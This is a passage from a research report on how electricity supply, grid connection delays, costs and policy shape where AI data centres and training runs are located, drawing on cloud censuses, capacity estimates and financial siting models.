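Chips lose value whether or not they are running, so the main cost of an outage is lost sales of computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates from a financial model that a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it begins running at full capacity.

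Revenue of $200 million a month is about $270,000 an hour, taking a month as 730 hours. If the grid fails 5% of the time, the site is without power for 438 hours a year and loses about $120 million in revenue. To keep running, it would have to generate 100 MW × 438 hours, or 43,800 MWh, on site. This would be worthwhile if that power cost less than $120 million ÷ 43,800, or about $2,700 per MWh. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put electricity at less than 5% of revenue for an American site, or at most about $140 per MWh. Backup power would therefore be better than leaving the chips idle even if it cost up to about 20 times as much as grid power.

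Diesel power costs far less than that. A large diesel generator burns roughly 270 litres per MWh. At an assumed price of $1.50 a litre, fuel costs about $405 per MWh, or $18 million for the year's outages. That is about 15% of the revenue it protects and less than 1% of the site's total revenue. At an assumed $1 million per megawatt, the generators would add $100 million to the cost of building the site, which is around $2.9 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price per gigawatt.

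The calculation has limits. Revenue per chip falls as newer chips arrive, and a company training its own model loses time instead of sales. Fuel deliveries could also become a problem, because the generators would burn 27,000 litres an hour at full load, nearly a full road tanker, and fuel may be scarce during the same crisis that brought down the grid. But the margin is so wide that large errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Even with the 190 days of outages a year that Nigerian firms reported, diesel at the same price would cost about $185 million a year and protect $1.2 billion in revenue. Unreliable supply gives a company a reason to prefer another country, but it doesn't make a commercial AI data centre unworkable.

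A university is in a much weaker position. Suppose it runs the 1,024-GPU cluster, which draws 2.35 MW, on a grid that also fails 5% of the time. It would need about 1,030 MWh of backup power a year, and the diesel would cost roughly $420,000. The company pays the same per megawatt, but it earns nearly seven dollars in revenue for every dollar of fuel, while the university usually has nothing to sell. The university must pay for the fuel, and another $2.4 million or so for generators, from a fixed budget or a research grant. With 190 days of outages, the fuel bill would rise to over $4 million a year.

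The university could skip the generators, buy only enough batteries to save a checkpoint and shut down cleanly, and accept the lost time. That would be sensible for many projects, but the university would still lose at least 5% of the computing time on a machine it could barely afford, and someone would have to restart jobs at night and at weekends. An inefficient building may cost more than the outages. Over a year of full operation, a building with a PUE of 1.80 would use about 6,900 MWh more than one with a PUE of 1.20, nearly seven times the electricity that the generators would supply.

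### Matching an older model with less power

The power needed to reach a given level of capability falls as developers find better algorithms, training data and model designs, which let a later model match an earlier one with fewer calculations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

To measure it, they first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and fitted these to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests with the formula:

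Score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on a test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Reducing a model to one number loses information. For example, Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. But researchers can use the scale to compare how much compute models of equal capability needed in different years.

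If one developer trains a model with 100 MW, a sixfold annual gain means another could reach the same capability a year later with about 17 MW, assuming the same chips and length of run. After two years it would need less than 3 MW, and soon afterwards the 1,024-GPU cluster would be enough. EPRI cites an older estimate of a threefold annual gain, which would cut the power needed to 33 MW after one year and 11 MW after two. At that rate, the cluster would be enough after nearly three and a half years.

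One example is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. It matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute. EPRI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took around 3 MW, against 27 MW for Llama. A single pair of models can't establish a rate, though, and DeepSeek had an unusually skilled engineering team. The catch-up calculation also assumes that the follower can learn the new methods. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a university with 17 MW would probably take longer than a year to catch up.

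In the year that the follower takes to catch up, the largest run grows from 100 MW to between 220 and 290 MW at the forecast growth rates, and it benefits from the same improvements in algorithms. The follower's 17 MW run then matches the previous year's best model with roughly a fifteenth of the power that the new best model needs. Better efficiency hasn't reduced the leaders' demand for power so far. After DeepSeek released R1, its next major model, in January 2025, every American hyperscaler announced a substantial increase in its AI investment for the year. A small power supply is therefore a much greater obstacle to leading the field than to reproducing what the leaders could do two or three years ago.

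### Splitting a run across several sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts in one place could spread a training run over smaller sites. This is already happening on a limited scale. Google trained versions of its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The main technical difficulty is keeping distant chips synchronised. In the 10 GW run that Epoch AI sketched, 23 sites next to existing gas plants in the eastern United States each hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch. Each batch takes about five seconds, after which all the sites must exchange their results before starting the next. This exchange must finish within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the 4,800 kilometres of fibre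 that link the sites. Sending the data takes most of the remaining time and requires links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

The whole network of links would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, and the run would take at most 105 days instead of 100. If these estimates are roughly right, neither distance nor the price of fibre prevents a company from splitting a very large run between sites. But every link can fail, the software is more complicated, and the company has to obtain permits in many places. Smaller sites have an advantage in the United States, where requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites for runs above 10 GW.

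Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a training method that needs far less communication. It divides the chips into separate "islands", each of which trains its own copy of the model and exchanges only small parts of it in the background, without waiting for the others. In simulations with eight data centres, this reduced the bandwidth required from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across four American regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Frontier models are far larger (Llama 3.1 405B had over 30 times as many parameters), so the method has yet to be shown to work at full scale.

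The islands could also make training less dependent on steady power. If one fails, the others carry on, and the failed one can rejoin later with an up-to-date copy of the model. Douillard and colleagues tested something similar with a small model by adding chips for only part of a run, as if they became available at night. With four times the usual number of chips during those periods, the run finished in 62% of the normal time. They simulated chip failures, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test with grid outages. But if the islands were in different grid regions, a blackout in one region should slow the run without stopping it.

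A country with an intermittent surplus of hydroelectric or solar power could in principle host one of these islands. The main difficulty is the cost of chips, because an island that runs half the time needs twice as many to do the same work. Cheap electricity can hardly make up for that when electricity is less than a twentieth of revenue. As long as chips are expensive, developers will want steady power, even if their software can do without it.

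Splitting a run also leaves the total power it needs almost unchanged. The smallest of the 23 sites in the 10 GW sketch has 300 MW, three times what the entire frontier run of early 2025 needed, and one company has to pay for all of them. Volunteers and small firms have tried to avoid this by pooling ordinary computers over the internet. The largest such efforts are growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier model this decade. Splitting mainly helps companies that already have the money for a frontier run and access to many medium-sized power supplies.

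## Counts of where AI computing is located

No public register lists the world's AI chips and where they run, so researchers have counted cloud sites, supercomputers, data centre capacity and large clusters of chips. The American share is about a fifth on some counts and more than three-quarters on another, so the result of any test of whether electricity explains where AI computing is located depends partly on which count it uses.

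### The Oxford censuses

The first systematic count, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), covered public cloud computing, which companies rent out on demand to anyone who pays. Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each a set of connected sites near a named city. Customers choose a region and can see which types of chip it offers. The paper used the websites and customer interfaces of six hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every region as of October 2023. It then checked each region for Nvidia's main AI chips: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2023, and two versions made for China. No region offered the versions made for China.

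One count listed 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. The United States had the better chips, with eight of the nine regions that offered H100s. The ninth was in the Netherlands.

The researchers sorted countries by the best chip available in each. Seventeen, including the United States and China, had A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training, and made up the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which are more useful for inference. The rest, the "Compute Desert", had no GPUs from these providers. This group included nearly all poor countries, but also Norway, Finland, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

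This method can't measure how many chips each region has. A region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands, and the providers keep the numbers secret. The researchers also interviewed ten experts, three of them at hyperscalers, but none would or could give figures. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so a count of chips would probably have shown more concentration.

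The census also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government machines. Meta's chief executive said in early 2024 that the company was investing in 340,000 A100s and H100s for its own use, none of which would appear in the census. Finland counted as part of the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a 2025 follow-up by the same group, supersedes the 2023 figures and adds three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine providers together have about 70% of the world market, so the count still leaves out a good deal of cloud computing. The table compares the two counts, using the 2025 results reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

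| | October 2023 | 2025 follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suitable for training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with inference chips only | 13 | 9 |
| AI regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI regions in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

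The 2023 figure for the European Union is the sum of the entries for its member states (the paper's own subtotal is 11).

Some of the changes may come from the method. European companies run only six of the 132 regions worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so the three new providers can account for at most six of the European Union's extra regions. The rest could be new sites, new chips at old sites or a wider definition of an AI chip. In South America, the number of countries with AI chips fell from four to one, Brazil. None of the four offered anything newer than the V100 in 2023, so providers may have retired an old product. South Africa was the only African country with AI chips in either count.

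The follow-up also classified AI regions by who runs them and who supplies the chips. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions and Chinese companies run 39. The United States has only 26 regions, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are in other countries. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them. Only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI regions run by a domestic company, at least among these nine providers.

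The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method. OECD's *AI compute* describes software that queries the providers' systems and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The software ranks chips in four tiers and gives each zone the tier of its best chip, even if the zone has only a few of them. The top tier, "capable of training", still includes the A100, so a country can qualify with a handful of six-year-old chips, whereas Meta needed 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rise from 17 to 24 countries is progress for researchers who want to train small models, but it is very weak evidence that more countries could host a frontier training run.

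### Estimates of computing capacity

Estimating capacity is harder because analysts must work out how many chips each site holds and how fast they are. They usually convert the total to H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total computing speed.

Nearly three in four advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned tally of Epoch AI's GPU cluster database published by Visuals for Humans, similarly puts the United States at 77.6% of computing speed, China at 10.8% and all other countries at 11.6%. The tally covers only the 482 of 786 clusters that have a confirmed location and known performance. It may also rest on the same data as Carnegie's figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts.

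Epoch AI built the cluster database mainly from media reports and public disclosures, so it probably undercounts places where companies disclose little, above all China. Supercomputer rankings have the same problem. In 2023, China had 32% of the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* puts its share in June 2025 at 9% of the machines and 2% of the list's total capacity, and describes the capacity figure as a likely underestimate. Chinese operators are much more likely to have stopped submitting their machines than to have switched most of them off.

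Satellite images make analysts less dependent on what companies disclose. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database covering 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Analysts find candidate sites through news, company announcements and the images themselves. They then estimate how much power a site can use from the size of its chillers and cooling towers, which must remove the heat from the chips. Permits and chip specifications help them convert that estimate into computing capacity.

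According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database had 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It has since grown to 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, an average of just over 200 MW each. The sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, because chips are sometimes idle or under maintenance.

A national split of this database would be misleading because Epoch AI began with American sites and is still extending its coverage abroad. If 90% of the compute it tracks were in the United States, that would be about 40% of the world total (0.44 × 0.9). Nobody has located the other 56%, so the true American share could be anywhere from 40% to 96%. The 2025 cluster figures have the same weakness. They remain the most useful guide to national shares, but "about three-quarters" could be far off.

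It is easier to establish who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers and misses some buyers, so the share is uncertain. All five companies are American, but they own data centres on several continents and rent much of their AI compute to others.

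The next table shows how the choice of count affects the result. Two of its counts aren't limited to AI. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) counts availability zones, each equivalent to one to three large data centres. The World Bank counts the power capacity of co-location data centres, whose owners rent space to other companies for their servers.

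| What the researchers counted | United States | China | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud availability zones, 2023 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, 2025 | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Co-location capacity, 2025 | Nearly 40% | 7% | About 53% |
| TOP500 supercomputer capacity, 2025 | About 50% | 2% | About 48% |
| Computing speed of known GPU clusters, 2025 | 78% | 11% | 12% |

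The American share is lowest when researchers count places and highest when they count AI hardware. Cloud providers need sites near customers in many countries, but they don't need to put the same amount of equipment in each country. The last row is the most relevant to frontier training, despite its gaps.

### Comparing computing with electricity and income

The IEA's comparison showed that developing economies other than China have a much smaller share of data centre capacity than of electricity generation, so electricity alone does not explain where AI computing is located.

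National income seems to fit better. The table uses World Bank figures for 2025. The last column divides each group's share of co-location capacity by its share of world gross domestic product (GDP), so a value of 1 means capacity is in proportion to income.

| | Population | GDP | Co-location capacity | Capacity relative to GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4% | 27% | Nearly 40% | 1.5 |
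| Europe and Central Asia | 11% | 27% | 22% | 0.8 |
| China | 17% | 17% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Other low- and middle-income countries | 65% | 19% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16% | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |

Developing countries other than China have about a quarter of the co-location capacity that would be proportionate to their population, but over four-fifths of what would be proportionate to their GDP. Relative to GDP, they do about as well as Europe and Central Asia. These figures somewhat overstate their position because they leave out many of the huge data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves, mostly in rich countries. This is probably why the World Bank's figure of 16% is higher than the IEA's, which is under 10%.

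If poor electricity supply were a serious obstacle in addition to low income, sub-Saharan Africa should have noticeably less capacity relative to its GDP than other developing regions. Its ratio of 0.5 suggests that it does, but the underlying shares are rounded to whole percentages. The true ratio could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 1, so these figures are too imprecise to answer the question.

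According to ratios Epoch AI published in 2025, China's average electricity load is about twice that of the United States, but known American clusters have seven times the computing speed of known Chinese ones. The United States therefore has about 14 times as much known AI compute per unit of electricity load. Undisclosed Chinese clusters would reduce the gap, but they would have to be enormous to close it. American limits on chip exports to China are a far more plausible explanation for the gap than a shortage of power.

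Electricity supply also poorly explains where GPUs are located among some smaller countries. Norway has very high electricity use per person, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have abundant gas, but in 2023 the six providers had no cloud regions with GPUs in any of them. They had five in Singapore, more than in any country except China and the United States. The World Bank reports that Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands have all temporarily paused construction of new data centres to reduce strain on their grids. Yet all three had A100s in 2023, and the Netherlands had the only H100s outside the United States.

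Companies built many of these data centres before power became scarce, which suggests that good connections and customer demand attracted them, and that electricity only later limited further building. Companies can also put new chips in the old buildings. Energy-rich countries have begun to catch up. In February 2026, Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had 16 cloud regions between them, up from seven in 2021, according to S&P Global (2026). South Africa still had Africa's only public cloud regions, although Oracle planned one in Kenya and two in Morocco.

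A country without enough power for data centres can rent computing from abroad. High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries almost none. If electricity were the main obstacle, countries with weak grids and plenty of demand should have bought a larger share. Cost is one likely reason they didn't. The World Bank reports that Amazon charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with H100 chips.

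This test isn't conclusive either. Recorded exports were worth only 4% of the three largest providers' revenue, so the trade figures probably miss most foreign sales. Unreliable electricity can also reduce demand as well as supply, because a firm with frequent power cuts and a poor internet connection has less use for rented computing. But the pattern suggests that many poor countries would have little AI computing even if their grids improved, unless their firms and governments could also afford to use it.

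### A statistical study of 84 countries

Chang and colleagues compared 84 countries' energy consumption with the presence and scale of their data centres. They found that countries that consume more energy tend to have more data centres. They also used mediation analysis, which divides an association into a direct part and a part that runs through a third factor. It indicated that the association is partly direct and partly due to these countries' greater "AI readiness", a measure of institutional and digital capacity. They conclude that energy availability is one of the core determinants of digital capacity, along with institutions and land-use planning.

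The association is believable, but energy is very hard to separate from income in a comparison of this kind, because rich countries use more energy and also have more customers, capital and engineers. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.8 with both energy use and data centres, and that energy use and data centres have no other connection. They would still have a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), which looks like a strong relationship.

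Adding AI readiness doesn't solve the problem, because readiness also rises with income. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that on the International Monetary Fund's readiness index, advanced economies score 0.68 on average, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. That index includes digital infrastructure, so if a study used one like it to predict the number of data centres, part of the relationship would come from how the index is built.

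Data centres can also be a cause of high electricity consumption, as they are in Ireland. And consumption doesn't measure spare firm capacity or how long a new site would wait for power, which matter more to a company choosing a location.

The researchers then examined where data centres are located within the 34 countries that have at least ten. Sites are widely spread in the United States and Canada but concentrated in cities in countries at an earlier stage of digital adoption. This might mean that customers and networks matter more than cheap power in newer markets. But in many poorer countries the big cities also have the most reliable electricity, so here too it is hard to separate the influence of customers and networks from that of power.

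### Early demand, economies of scale, export controls and latency

Interviewees for the 2024 Oxford census gave several explanations for America's lead in advanced chips, but electricity supply wasn't among those that Lehdonvirta and colleagues reported. The sample was small, with ten people found through the researchers' own professional networks, though three of them worked for the companies that decide where the chips go.

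Export controls are the simplest explanation for China's older chips. The American government barred sales of the A100 and H100 there, while the older V100 remained legal. Chinese cloud providers could still offer some A100s they had imported before the controls took effect. Some advanced chips may also have reached China through unofficial channels. One interviewee thought these would be in private clusters, because a public cloud provider that openly broke the rules would risk losing its legal supplies from Nvidia. Export controls can't explain why most other countries also had older chips.

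Early demand and economies of scale may explain more. The first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, so cloud providers put their best chips there. A few very large clusters are more useful for training than many small ones, and few customers need them. "So there's no point spreading the capacity everywhere," one interviewee said. Developers in other countries could train their models in American data centres with little loss of speed. Their demand therefore led to little construction abroad, so the United States kept its early lead.

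For inference, latency (the delay before a response) and the cost of moving data favour sites near users. This would explain why V100s were spread more evenly across the world than A100s. Law and politics can also bring training closer to users. Britain, France and Japan each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s, perhaps because some of their public bodies and companies had data they couldn't send to the United States.

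Another possibility is that new chips reach American data centres first and take time to spread, because Nvidia's distribution network is strongest at home. In that case the differences between countries should shrink, whereas they should last if economies of scale matter more. More countries had chips suitable for training in 2025 than in 2023, which fits the idea that chips spread slowly, but five American companies increased their share of the world's AI compute over much the same period. Older chips may be spreading while the newest and largest clusters stay concentrated.

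Politics also affects whose data centres a country gets. In a 2025 study of 316 availability zones outside the United States and mainland China, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a zone was run by an American company rather than a Chinese one. American companies ran 219 of the zones and Chinese companies 97. The odds that a zone was American were 1.46 times as high when a country's balance of imports favoured the United States over China by one more standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between countries). Closer security cooperation with the United States multiplied the odds by 1.35, and a history of military disputes with it by 0.67. These estimates were no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for other differences between the 37 countries and territories, a small sample for such a model.

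The regression compares only places that already have data centres. The researchers did not model which countries get any, and they note that such a model would also need to include market size, climate and energy availability.

The Oxford interviews took place between October 2023 and April 2024, when even the largest AI sites were small by current standards. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and in late 2025 Epoch AI expected the largest of 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to have 1.4 million. Many existing grids could power the earlier clusters, so it made sense for companies to build near their engineers and customers. Far fewer places are suitable for a site that needs a gigawatt or more, so electricity probably influences where companies build more now than it did for the sites in the 2023 census.

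## Financial and siting models of where data centres go

Several models published in 2026 estimate where companies will build, or should build, now that the largest sites need a gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate what the same data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict where six American companies will expand, and compares the resulting demand with local electricity supply. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates where new data centres would go if a planner minimised costs worldwide. None of the three uses household electricity access as an input.

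### The value of one data centre in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100 MW data centre that a hyperscaler builds on an empty site and fills with GB200s, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. They run the model for Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

For each of twelve years, the model subtracts a site's costs and taxes from its revenue. It discounts the result by about 6% a year after inflation, the estimated cost of capital for a big technology company. It then adds a value for the business at the end of the twelve years, set at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The total is the site's life cycle value, which is roughly $10 billion in the United States.

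The site earns revenue by renting out chips, initially at $10 an hour each, with 70% of them in use at any time. That is about $5,100 per chip per month, so the site's opening revenue of nearly $200 million a month implies about 39,000 chips. Rental prices fall as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

Chips and other computer equipment make up about 70% of the initial cost in the data behind the model, and about 80% in a breakdown by Bank of America. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference to the total. If everything else, including construction, cost 20% less in one country than in another, the total would be 6% lower (20% of 30%), a saving of about $170 million on a $2.9 billion site.

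The table shows how much value the American site loses when one input changes.

| Change | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| Operation starts 18 months late | $877 million |
| Operation starts a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Operation starts six months late | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
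| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Hot climate increases cooling | $60 million |

A six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay because the model discounts money in whole years. On these figures, a company could pay about 2.2 times the American electricity price and still break even if doing so brought the site online a year sooner.

The cost of delay follows almost directly from the discount rate, because the owner still earns the revenue, only later. At a 6% discount rate, moving all of a site's income and spending back a year cuts its value by 5.7%, close to the model's loss of about 5.5%. With a discount rate below about 4.5%, doubled electricity prices would probably cost more than a year's delay.

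A late start probably costs a frontier developer more than the model's estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a company whose data centre opens earlier can train better models sooner and use them to win customers. Chips may also arrive before the power does. If $2 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over four years, storing them for a year costs $500 million, which would nearly double the cost of the delay.

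### Time to power and the rankings

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that time to power is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take two to three years. Each figure averages two approaches: waiting for a grid connection, and running on gas turbines or engines on site until the connection is ready. The estimates leave out early planning and the year or so that a site takes to reach full power.

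The American figure has the best support. In Epoch AI's data on 20 American sites, those with their own power took 13 months on average, compared with 25 for those on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, because queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. They had much less data for the other countries. India's grid estimate of 39 months is based mainly on two projects, and the UAE figure depends largely on forecasts for one unfinished campus. They report moderate to high confidence for the United States and moderate to low confidence for the other countries.

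The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the second-placed United States, and Germany ranks last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and if they took nine months less, the United States would rank first. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. The default ranking ignores the 2026 war with Iran. In the worst case for the war that Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested, the UAE falls to sixth.

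Speed explains only part of these differences. The UAE is two months faster than the United States, which is worth about 0.9% of the site's value at the model's average cost of delay. Most of its 3.5% lead must come from other inputs, such as tax, or from rounding to whole years. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the same two countries without counting differences in connection time. It finds that their total costs are similar and that energy is cheaper in the United States.

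Electricity prices can also differ between countries by more than the doubling in the table, and British industrial prices are about three times American ones. By simple proportion, paying British prices would cost the American site about $880 million, while the ten extra months for a British project would cost about $450 million. For a company choosing between these two countries, the price of power may matter about twice as much as the delay. Tax can also matter as much as delay. The ranking leaves out a twenty-year tax holiday that India has announced for foreign data centre operators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that it could save an eligible site more than $500 million and might lift India above the United States in the ranking.

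The model's most fragile assumption is that a site earns the same revenue in every country. Most costs stay the same when revenue rises, so 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore rank demand above location and advise governments to be cautious about subsidising data centres. A 2% difference in revenue could also reverse the order of the UAE and the United States. They found that cloud rental prices for an older generation of chips were within a 10% band in most of the countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. At the model's ratio, 23% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 39% and probably put South Korea first, despite its slow grid. Those prices are for inference, however, and could fall as more data centres open.

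The model offers little evidence about poor countries because it includes no country in Africa or Latin America, leaves out the cost of an unreliable grid, and applies the same 6% cost of capital everywhere. The 100 MW site it uses is also about a tenth of the size of the largest AI data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the results carry over to larger sites because most costs grow in proportion to size. That is reasonable for costs but less so for the time needed to supply power, since a grid with 100 MW to spare may need new lines and power stations to supply a gigawatt.

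The paper also urges democracies to host more of the world's AI computing and to speed up permits and grid connections. This policy aim doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the headline comparison of a year's delay with a doubling of American power prices supports the recommendation more strongly than a comparison with British prices would.

Two other studies support the view that cheap electricity is a weak attraction for data centres, though neither tests the country rankings. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models sites across the continental United States and finds that the value of starting early far outweighs regional differences in energy costs. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, writing for KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, find that how fully a site uses its chips and how efficient those chips are affect project costs more than electricity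 tariffs do.

### Grid queues, transformers and on-site power

Time to power is long mainly because grids grow more slowly than companies can build data centres. A very large data centre takes one to two years to build, according to Qu and colleagues, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and construct. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compiled reported waits for data centre connections:

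| Place | Reported wait |
| --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Kanto, the region around Tokyo | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Italy and Malaysia | Under 3 years |
| Queensland, Australia | More than 2 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection, which slows the growth of supply. In the United States, the average wait was five years in 2023, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Wind and solar projects tend to be smaller and more numerous than older power stations, and they have overwhelmed a system designed for fewer applications. American companies also built about 700 miles of transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous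 five years.

Transformers are another bottleneck. They change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then supply customers. Manufacturers make the largest ones to order. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the average wait in North America was one year. It is now more than two years, and some buyers wait five. Skilled workers are scarce, and many important parts come from China, which makes supply vulnerable to tariffs.

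Queue figures need some care because researchers sometimes use the queue for power stations to estimate the wait for data centres, which is a different process. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* does this for lack of better data and puts the typical wait at four to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues looked at actual data centre projects and settled on two and a half years for an American site on the grid.

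Many applications also come from projects that nobody will build. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, warns that speculative and duplicate filings make queues a poor guide to real demand. Industry insiders cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that two-thirds of data centre requests disappear when developers have to pay. A speculative application can still delay a real one, because the grid operator has to process both.

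Some of the delay comes from rules that governments and grid operators can change. The Texas operator lets power stations connect before all necessary line upgrades are complete, and cuts their output when lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Data centres that accept similar limits could also use more sites. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (Kim, Dong and Xie, 2026) tested this on a simulated grid modelled on Texas, with 2,000 connection points. Flexible operation increased feasible siting options by 9–17% for a 1 GW load and 19–21% for 2 GW.

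Companies can also avoid the queue with on-site ("behind-the-meter") power, usually from gas turbines or engines. In the United States, this brings the first chips online about a year sooner. In the Carnegie model, a year is worth $543 million, so a developer would still gain substantially if turbine prices doubled, which would add $168 million in costs. About 30% of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power.

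Most operators see on-site power as a temporary source until the grid connection is ready. It usually costs more than grid power, pollutes the local air, and becomes difficult at the scale of gigawatts. Large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, arrive in three to four months but are much more expensive. Solar panels with batteries are quick to make but need a lot of land. On-site power can therefore make up for a congested public grid only if a company can get fuel and equipment and pay for both.

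### The Power Stress Index

Chen and colleagues' Power Stress Index compares data centres' electricity use in a region with the region's total generation:

Power Stress Index = yearly data centre demand ÷ yearly electricity generation

Chen and colleagues project an index for 2030 that divides the electricity data centres use in a region by the electricity the region generates, so 20 TWh of use and 80 TWh of generation give 0.25. The projected index is close to 0.5 in Ireland, above 0.25 in Oregon, and below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia. The paper's results section puts the start of high stress at 0.25, but its description of the method calls that level moderate and puts high stress above 0.40.

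To predict new sites, Chen and colleagues collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 about Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Software picked out passages about expansion, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used them to name likely regions. Each region's probability depends on how relevant the passages are (R) and how positive their tone is (S):

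Probability for a region = (S × R) ÷ the sum of S × R over all regions

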